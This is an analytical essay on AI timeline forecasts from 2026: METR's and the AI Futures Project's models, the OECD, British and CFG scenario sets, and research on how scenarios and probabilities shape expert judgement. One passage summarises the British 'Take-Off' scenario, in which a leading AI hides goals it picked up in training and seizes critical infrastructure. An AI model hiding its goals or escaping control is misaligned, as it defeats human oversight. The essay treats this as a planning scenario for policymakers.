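Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, very complex. He showed that changing a single parameter, which sets whether horizon doublings get easier or harder, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), he described an eight-parameter alternative that he had spent about 15 hours on.

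Kwa left out the time horizon and modelled *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*).

Here *C* is compute, *S* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further gains in effective compute increase automation. People do the remaining tasks and limit the pace, so human researchers finish their work 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

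Kwa guessed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. He thought effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the share from 50% to 73%. Under the formula, raising it from 50% to 99% would then require growth by a factor of 1,000 to 240 million. Kwa assumed that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that constant pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

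In the full model, the pace changes as AI takes over more of the research and as growth in compute slows. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, close to Lifland's December median for the automated coder, although the milestones differ. Several of Kwa's assumptions should make his dates late. For example, AI never automates everything in his model, and its horizon never grows faster than exponentially. But he also let extra compute make up for a shortage of labour more easily than the larger model does, which makes the dates earlier.

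He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. This conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. He took his parameter values partly from existing models of AI timelines and partly from asking around, so the two models could agree because they share guesses. He also could not test his model against past data, because AI had automated hardly any research before 2025.

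His simplification does show the source of the disagreement. Two parameters moved the median date much more than the others: how quickly greater capability leads to more automation, and how fast software improvements become harder to find. How researchers divide their effort between labour and compute mattered less, because both were growing quickly.

### Earlier again in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved Lifland's to mid-2030, from a previous median that it lists as early 2032.

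Two of Kokotajlo's changes show that his forecast relies on both measurement and impression. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of newer METR data. He also cut the horizon he thought was needed to replace coders from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. From a starting horizon of an hour and a half, reaching three working years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new pace. In this simplified calculation, the two changes together bring the date forward by two years.

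By August the group was less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of dating the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift at which AI could replace all coders at 20:

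5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months.

That leads to May 2028. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study, as roughly the smallest uplift AI could be giving. From that figure, the same calculation gives about 44 months, which leads to the spring of 2030. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

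All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods were less independent than they look, because the same people chose the parameters for all of them, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before he set his own values. The forecasters also still disagreed. When a reader commented on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were not converging, a team member agreed that this was a growing worry.

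The forecasts jumped in November, after METR published findings from inside Anthropic that progress there had nearly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of AI causing that much speedup by November.

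| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last two rows is harder than the one in the first two, so the table understates how far the forecasts moved. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

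The group reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the trend in the share of work that AI does at Anthropic gave late 2027, and doing the same with staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. For the full model, the group kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027.

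That last figure is the least reliable, because if fewer than 4% of runs reach 1.7, fewer than 40 out of 1,000 are left to set the new median. Those runs combine parameter values from the edges of the forecasters' ranges, and nobody had much reason to check whether such values made sense together. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and his co-authors investigated why the model had been so far off but could not reach a firm conclusion.

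According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the new forecasts rely heavily on one report about one company. If the true acceleration were at the low end of METR's range and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.24 times, which would hardly have justified revising the forecasts. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people overreacted.

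### How the scenario has fared

*AI 2027* contained many figures that anyone could check long before 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared them with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends about 12 months later. Dividing both periods by 0.65 gives a takeoff that starts in late 2027 and ends in mid-2029.

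The 65% figure is an average across different kinds of predictions. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the mean and median over individual predictions were 75% and 84%. By August, more data had raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. In November, the group calculated that the part of the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

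The scenario was right that coding would be the first job AI transformed, in early 2026, and roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. It wrongly predicted that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how well AI companies would protect themselves against skilled criminals. Naam objects that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success in the company's own research grew much more slowly than in the scenario.

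### What the probabilities mean

The random sampling covers uncertainty about the values inside a model, but not about whether the model is right. Suppose a planner is unsure whether horizon doublings get easier or harder. If they get easier, she gives the automated coder a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, and if they get harder, a 5% chance. More simulation cannot determine how much weight to give each case. Equal weights produce an overall probability of 47.5%, four-to-one odds on the first case produce 73%, and four-to-one odds on the second produce 22%.

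Forecasters also use judgement when they correct the model's results by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought his version's 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. The group's website now shows Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's. This change alone would have shown an earlier date to visitors who kept the default settings.

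The probabilities are also conditional on nobody slowing AI down. The forecasters agreed on this condition only in August 2026. Until then, they had not agreed on whether they were forecasting under that condition or predicting what would actually happen. A government considering a slowdown can use such a conditional forecast directly, but a company planning its workforce has to add its own estimate of what governments will do.

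In a reply to a reader, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project expected another year of evidence to reduce the uncertainty about the dates on average. But he thought the uncertainty might grow if progress turned out to be slow, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

The group thinks its model is worth publishing even if readers don't trust the dates. It thinks few experts have closely studied when advanced AI will arrive. Building a model requires stating assumptions, and readers can replace the ones they reject and see how much the results change. The group could discover that its old model left out diminishing returns only because it had written the model down. It also believes that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. For instance, an earlier model by Tom Davidson originally put general AI in 2040, and with newer data on compute and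 algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Critics answer that people act on the first version they read. Most readers of *AI 2027*, including those in government, read its dates before anyone had corrected the model behind them. A planner can reduce this danger by using the model as Kwa did, to learn which parameter changes the result, and then checking whether changing that parameter would also change her decision. For example, if she would build a testing laboratory whenever the chance of an automated coder by 2030 exceeded 20%, she would build it under all three results above.

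Such a distribution is also hard to prove wrong. In *AI #194*, the blogger who thought the November revisions excessive points out that half of all events happen after a well-calibrated forecaster's median date. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that alone will not discredit someone who gave it a 55% chance. Although the scenario came with no probability, it is easier to check because it stated what AI should be able to do and how much compute companies should have at each point.

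## AI scenarios from the OECD and the British government

In the first half of 2026, two official bodies published scenarios for AI in 2030 and declined to say how likely any of them was. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published four in February. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and civil servants, published five in June. Both bodies wanted officials to test their policies against several different futures, whereas *AI 2027* had tried to predict what would happen.

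### The OECD's four paths

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics. They named their four paths Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. For each, they described what AI could do in 2030, listed the evidence for and against it, and picked a historical parallel.

They then scored the paths on nine indicators of ability, ranging from language and memory to the control of robots. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. On the slowest path, those scores don't change by 2030. On the fastest, AI reaches 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two physical ones. The scores for 2030 are the team's judgements.

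The team also extrapolated the time horizon to make the paths more concrete. For software, it started from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, then applied a different rule to each path.

| Path | Historical parallel | Rule for the time horizon | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Speed of airliners after 1960 | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Discovery of antibiotics | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
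| Progress Continues | Computer chips | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | DNA sequencing | Each doubling is 10% faster | over a month |

These are days of 24 hours. Eight doublings of 137 minutes make about 585 hours, which is 24 days of continuous work or 73 eight-hour working days. The team likewise counts a month as 730 hours, while a working month has about 167. It did not extrapolate beyond a month because it thought the time horizon would stop being a useful measure there.

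The same rules give very different results for other kinds of task. Horizons for scientific questions had been doubling every 2.5 months, so they exceed a month by 2030 even if progress slows. Those for self-driving cars had been doubling every 20 months and reach only about a day even if progress accelerates. A transport ministry and a patent office could therefore expect the same path for AI progress and still need quite different plans.

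For each path, Hobbs and colleagues also wrote two variations in which abilities improve unevenly. In one, Forgetful AI, models become good at creative work and checking their own reasoning but fail at tasks that require remembering something new.

### Morphological analysis in Britain

The British team began in 2023 and had to work quickly to be ready for an international summit on AI safety that November. It consulted more than 70 experts and used morphological analysis, a method for working through the possible combinations of several uncertain factors. The results are in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

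The British government team chose five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It then compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team turned those into stories.

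The method narrows the set of combinations mainly by comparing pairs. If the team had decided, for example, that very weak AI could not be in very heavy use, that judgement would have removed 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can take 2³ = 8 forms. A second such judgement, about two of the remaining uncertainties, would have removed another 6 and left 18. This makes the method quick, but one mistaken judgement can remove a quarter of the possible futures before anyone has looked at them.

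The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the 2023 scenarios. It treats the effect on jobs as a separate, sixth uncertainty and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. It rewrites all five scenarios but keeps many of the old themes. The 2023 team had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, but the update adds one, Augmented Growth, for balance.

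| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. In an annex, Slow Burn gets a 2 for access instead of a 3. The choice of combinations matters more than the scores. The only scenario with the highest capability has the lowest security, so a planner studying how very capable AI would affect hospitals or tax revenue must also assume that AI has escaped human control. One of the 2023 scenarios combined a 5 for capability with a 4 for safety, but the new set has no similar combination.

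The number of scenarios that share an outcome also isn't evidence of how likely that outcome is. Two of the five scenarios scored 5 for capability in 2023, but only one did in 2026, because the team merged two that overlapped. A reader who gave the scenarios equal weight would conclude that the chance of extremely capable AI had halved during three years of rapid progress.

The two official sets of scenarios also differ on the slowest plausible future. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence could not rule out a plateau at about the 2025 level of capability. The British team gave its lowest score to systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, with progress slowing only after 2028. The British team had seen several more months of progress, but the difference also shows how much judgments of plausibility depend on who makes them.

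### The fastest scenario in each set

Hobbs and colleagues attribute Progress Accelerates to larger training runs, new algorithms and growing help from AI in writing software, but do not estimate how much each would contribute. They call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and show that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were only 3% faster.

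They do include Epoch AI's 2024 limits on compute, but use them to argue that present trends could last until 2030, which supports Progress Continues. They do not use these limits to work out how far Progress Accelerates could go, and they calculate no limit for algorithms. One of the variations continues to superintelligence, so Progress Accelerates is not the fastest future in their paper.

The British Take-Off scenario has a clearer mechanism, the software feedback loop. From 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at nearly all mental work. The United States and China race each other and neglect safety. Meanwhile, the leading system hides goals it picked up in training and gains control of critical infrastructure.

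The Government Office for Science does not calculate how fast the loop would run or how much compute it would need, and gives no reason for choosing 2029 rather than 2027 or 2033. For the scenarios with high adoption, including Take-Off, it assumes in an annex that total computing power and training efficiency keep growing at their historical rates. It recommends further modelling to find out what technical limits might prevent such futures. It also explains that the ends of its scales are "not absolute minima or maxima".

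The fastest scenario in each report is therefore only the fastest one its authors thought worth describing. A high-end scenario like those used for sea level would need a chain of causes with a defensible number for each. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator deciding how much computing power to buy for testing models, because Take-Off contains no figure to prepare for and no reason to think that 2030 could not be more extreme. It matters little to an education department discussing what schools would be for if AI outperformed teachers.

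The authors have a partial excuse, because the feedback loop is very hard to quantify. But they could have calculated an upper limit on compute and checked whether Take-Off would exceed it.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, went a little further with compute. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer dominates. The scenarios are a plateau, a take-off, dominance by a few companies, an arms race and international diplomacy.

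CFG also used morphological analysis, with nine yes-or-no questions such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. These questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded many sets by looking at pairs and triplets of answers, and sorted the rest into about ten types.

It discarded some scenarios that it considered possible. For example, it left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the list short. This is a sensible way to choose material for a workshop, but the final set makes the future look more dangerous than the evidence alone would.

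CFG gave each scenario a growth rate for the compute used in the largest training run. In its take-off scenario, this compute grows 3.5-fold a year at first, and that factor then shrinks by 10% each year. The largest run grows from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 to between 0.9 × 10²⁹ and 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, depending on when the slowing begins. CFG took its upper bound of 10²⁹ FLOP from Epoch AI. A high-end scenario with looser constraints allows about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at least five times as much as CFG's largest run.

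Anyone can check these figures. In the plateau scenario, the largest public models are trained with well over 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026 and still lose track of long tasks. In reality, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of had used about half that much compute, though others may have gone unreported. AI agents could already do far more than in the scenario. CFG had warned that compute and capability need not rise together.

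### Month-long tasks before 2030

The middle paths in the OECD and British government scenarios both include AI that can do month-long tasks. In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. In the two British scenarios rated 3 for capability, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer.

METR's figures from November 2026 suggest that software, at least, could get there much sooner. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours after

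log₂(167 / 27) × 3.6 ≈ 2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months,

or in September 2027. This is the quickest reading. The OECD's month of 730 hours would take longer, and so would a higher standard of reliability. Hobbs and colleagues note that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, could do 26-minute tasks with 80% success, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon in November 2026 was about five hours.

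| Task length and success rate | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours at 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 730 hours at 50% | 4.8 | April 2028 | August 2029 |
| 167 hours at 80% | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 730 hours at 80% | 7.2 | January 2029 | January 2031 |

Only the most demanding combination, at the slower pace, is reached after mid-2030. But the calculation covers only tasks with checkable answers, while the middle paths also include managing colleagues, handling ambiguous instructions and making few mistakes. A horizon of 167 hours in 2027 would therefore not prove that either middle path had arrived early. The trend could also break, for example if compute grows more slowly.

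The slow paths have matched events less well. In Progress Stalls, the software horizon stops at about 4 hours, but the Government Office for Science puts the best horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, when the OECD published its paper. By November, the OECD's constant pace would have given a horizon of about 8 hours, and even its accelerating pace about 9. METR's figure was three times as high, though on a newer set of tasks. Planners can no longer use 4 hours as the low case for software, although progress could still stall at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues describe such a path, with rapid advances until 2027 followed by a plateau.

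The British team could have seen the faster pace in its own figures, which show the horizon rising from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling about every three months, yet the team's annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. Even at seven months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 167 hours by the spring of 2028. The team did warn that METR's data were only one of its sources and that it had not simply extrapolated from them.

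The two official sets of scenarios are not independent, so their agreement adds little confidence. Both teams relied on METR and Epoch AI. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, advised the British team, and the two fastest scenarios describe robots' abilities in almost the same words. By November, the AI Futures Project's median forecast dates for a superhuman AI researcher were two years before Take-Off begins.

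### How the health department used the scenarios

The British Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have tested policies against the 2023 scenarios and that demand for them is steady. It describes one case in detail, from the Department of Health and Social Care.

The department took high AI capability as given because it saw the strategic question for health and care as how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, and who would profit from it. It therefore dropped the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extending each further into the future. It also adapted four of the remaining uncertainties to its own field. Cooperation, for instance, became partly a question of whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it from abroad.

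Staff then examined the same topics in all three scenarios, including the workforce, patients' experience and equal access to care. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing, and revised them in response. The account mentions no policy that changed as a result of the exercise.

By dropping the slow-progress scenarios, the department effectively gave them a probability of zero or judged that they would not affect its decisions. That judgement would be sound for some decisions, such as setting rules on who is liable when AI misreads a scan, because those rules are worth having at any level of capability. It would not be sound for a large purchase. If a hospital group spends £40 million on computing power that pays off only if AI becomes much more capable, slow progress could waste the whole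 sum. Leaving out the slow-progress scenarios hides this possible loss and makes buying look safer than it is.

The department's assumption of high AI capability looked more plausible by November 2026 than it had in June. But much of health care involves touching patients, moving equipment and talking to frightened people. In the OECD's middle path, AI scores only 3 for physical manipulation in 2030. Even under its assumption, the department could have kept one scenario in which AI was excellent at screen-based work but of little use on a ward.

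It also chose which uncertainty to remove before testing any plans, much as RAND's researchers did with their first four water scenarios. With little effort, it could have tried each proposed policy once in Slow Burn and dropped the scenario only if nothing changed.

### The case for withholding probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely. The experts also thought that developments nobody had considered could make any forecast wrong. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, preferring that readers discuss how decisions could lead to each future.

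The British scenarios provide a more technical reason not to assign probabilities. They are not mutually exclusive, and according to the report, the real future will probably mix elements of several or move from one to another. Probabilities must add up to 100% across outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case, but five scenarios picked from 15,625 combinations do neither. A forecaster asked for the probability of Transformation Economy would first have to decide how closely the world must resemble it, and could give almost any answer depending on that choice.

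Both British sets also leave out any new policy by the British government, so that officials can use them to compare policies. A probability for such a scenario would be conditional on the government adopting no new policy, which the scenario's authors consider implausible. Leaving out new policy partly answers the objection from 2001 that forecasts change what people do, because the scenarios do not describe the British government's own choices, although they still describe those of the US and Chinese governments.

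The Government Office for Science goes too far when it argues that more data cannot resolve uncertainty, since a year of measurements exceeded the OECD's lowest figure for software. The Office's own findings also contain forecasts. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and nations compete there. Readers can infer that the Office considers Open Frontier unlikely, but not how unlikely.

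A user with a limited budget needs to know. Imagine a department that has £10 million and can afford only one of two measures. Retraining office workers would prevent £60 million of losses in Transformation Economy, and keeping manual backups for essential services would prevent £200 million in Take-Off. Neither helps in the other scenarios. Testing both measures in all five scenarios shows that each is worth its cost in one of them, which does not settle the choice. The backups are the better purchase if

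200 × *P*(Take-Off) > 60 × *P*(Transformation Economy),

that is, if Take-Off is more than 30% as likely as Transformation Economy. The department has to know which side of 30% the ratio falls on.

The authors suggest giving priority to actions that help in more than one scenario. This is good advice when such actions exist and are cheap. Otherwise, it ranks actions by how many scenarios they help in, not by how likely those scenarios are, and the number depends on how the team divided up the future. The middle level of capability has two scenarios and the highest has only one, Take-Off, so an action suited to the middle level ranks above one suited to the highest, however likely Take-Off is.

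The department could keep the five stories without probabilities and ask experts how likely each of the three capability trajectories behind them is, with progress slowing, continuing or accelerating by 2030. With clear thresholds, the trajectories would exclude one another and cover nearly every case. Rough probability ranges would be enough for many decisions. Hobbs and colleagues had already gathered some evidence for such an estimate. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, and only some thought Progress Accelerates was plausible by 2030.

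## What tests of forecasters and scenario users show

The OECD and British teams expected officials to plan better after working with scenarios. People who prefer forecasts expect experts' probabilities to be at least somewhat accurate. Researchers have tested both expectations since the 1980s.

### How detail changes a probability

In April 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to judge the chances of several events in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, and 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

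Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year at 0.47%.

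No participant saw both versions, so mentioning the invasion may have reminded the second group of a danger the first had overlooked. But people also contradict themselves when they see both quantities. In one study, 147 students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students. When the psychologists asked a new sample how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. A planner who wants odds for a scenario may therefore do better to ask in how many of 100 possible futures it would happen.

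Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to judge its probability. They also warned that people underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A regulator who reads one vivid account of an AI accident may overestimate the chance of that particular accident and still underestimate the overall chance of an AI accident.

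### Probabilities that add up to 158%

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average (Econlib 2006, summarising Tetlock's book on expert judgement).

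Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, reducing an outcome rated at 40% to about 25%. The forecasts would still be less accurate than before, because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that never happened. Open-minded specialists in the subject were affected most, although Tetlock had found that open-minded experts generally forecast better than those who relied on one big theory. A department that wants probabilities from its experts could collect them before the experts read any scenarios, and check that they add up to 100% if it asks again afterwards.

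Taking more possibilities seriously can also be an advantage, because people are usually too sure of themselves. According to *Unpacking the Future*, the ranges that people give with 90% confidence tend to contain only 50 to 60% of the actual results. Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and found that they widened their ranges after using scenarios. He suggested that scenarios use one bias, people's weakness for detailed stories, to counteract another, overconfidence. If so, a workshop could improve an expert's range for next year's AI time horizon while making the probability they give to any one story about it less accurate.

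Schoemaker had no control group, however. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues contrast his result with a controlled 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek. Psychology students in that experiment forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who used scenarios became more confident. The results may differ because Schoemaker's students knew more about their topics.

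### Choices after using scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people who make such decisions for a living. In three workshops at American transport agencies, executives, officials and other experts judged which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. Later that day, everyone heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

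In the first two workshops, 55% and 69% of the judgements changed, but confidence stayed the same overall. At the port that hosted the second workshop, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. Experts' judgements tended to shift in favour of investments that were useful in the scenario they happened to receive. Halfway through the second workshop, 63% of the changed judgements about such investments had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Britain's health department kept only scenarios with highly capable AI, which may have pushed its staff towards purchases that suit such AI.

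In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to pay for 13 kinds of infrastructure, with options ranging from specific projects to a sum of money that planners could allocate later. The share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs.

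Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared scenarios with forecasts directly. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that gave them either scenarios or forecasts. Columbia University's project description of the same name says the idea behind the project was that scenarios lead people to design additional and more adaptable options. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario users chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

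Whether they chose better depends on the decision rule. A ministry that considers only its worst case builds the full testing laboratory even when waiting has a much lower expected loss. The fishery experiment is good evidence that scenarios make people more cautious, which will be welcome to someone who already thinks officials neglect extreme outcomes but not to someone who thinks they waste money on precautions. In an earlier experiment by Meissner and Wulf, students who used scenarios were less influenced by how a problem was worded and rated their own decisions more highly, but such ratings are a poor measure of quality.

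Scenarios can make routine decisions worse. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, participants predicted demand for a product and decided how much to produce. Some had only past sales figures. Others also had scenarios, which could harm both their predictions and their production decisions. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index under a best or worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts. An official who reads one scenario in which AI progress stalls and another in which it takes off might likewise exaggerate the consequences of both.

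### Scoring probabilities

Researchers can test probabilities more directly, by waiting to see what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast for each possible outcome and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The rule rewards honesty, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

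Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used this score to compare two kinds of training. They randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different training and teamwork conditions in the first year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Some volunteers learned to imagine more futures while avoiding incoherent stories and probabilities that total more than 100%. Others learned to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and extend trends. Each course took about 45 minutes. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

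| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In teams, first week | In teams, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Across all 85 questions that year, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. So scenario thinking can improve forecasts when people also learn to keep their probabilities coherent. But most of the improvement in the table comes from waiting until the last week, when more of the answer was known. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts for 2030.

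In the second year the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into teams of their own. These "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, while ordinary teams scored about 0.4.

### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters did much less well on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and discussed their reasons with one another. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

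In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to that result and to AI's scores on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
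| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the 2.3% and 8.6% probabilities for the olympiad have Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, both far worse than the 0.5 a 50% forecast would get.

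All four results depended on how fast AI models improved, so someone who misjudged that would probably have missed them all. The four questions therefore amount to little more than one test, on which both groups did badly, though the experts did less badly than the superforecasters. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four results gives a combined probability about 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters, but this calculation is valid only if the results were independent.

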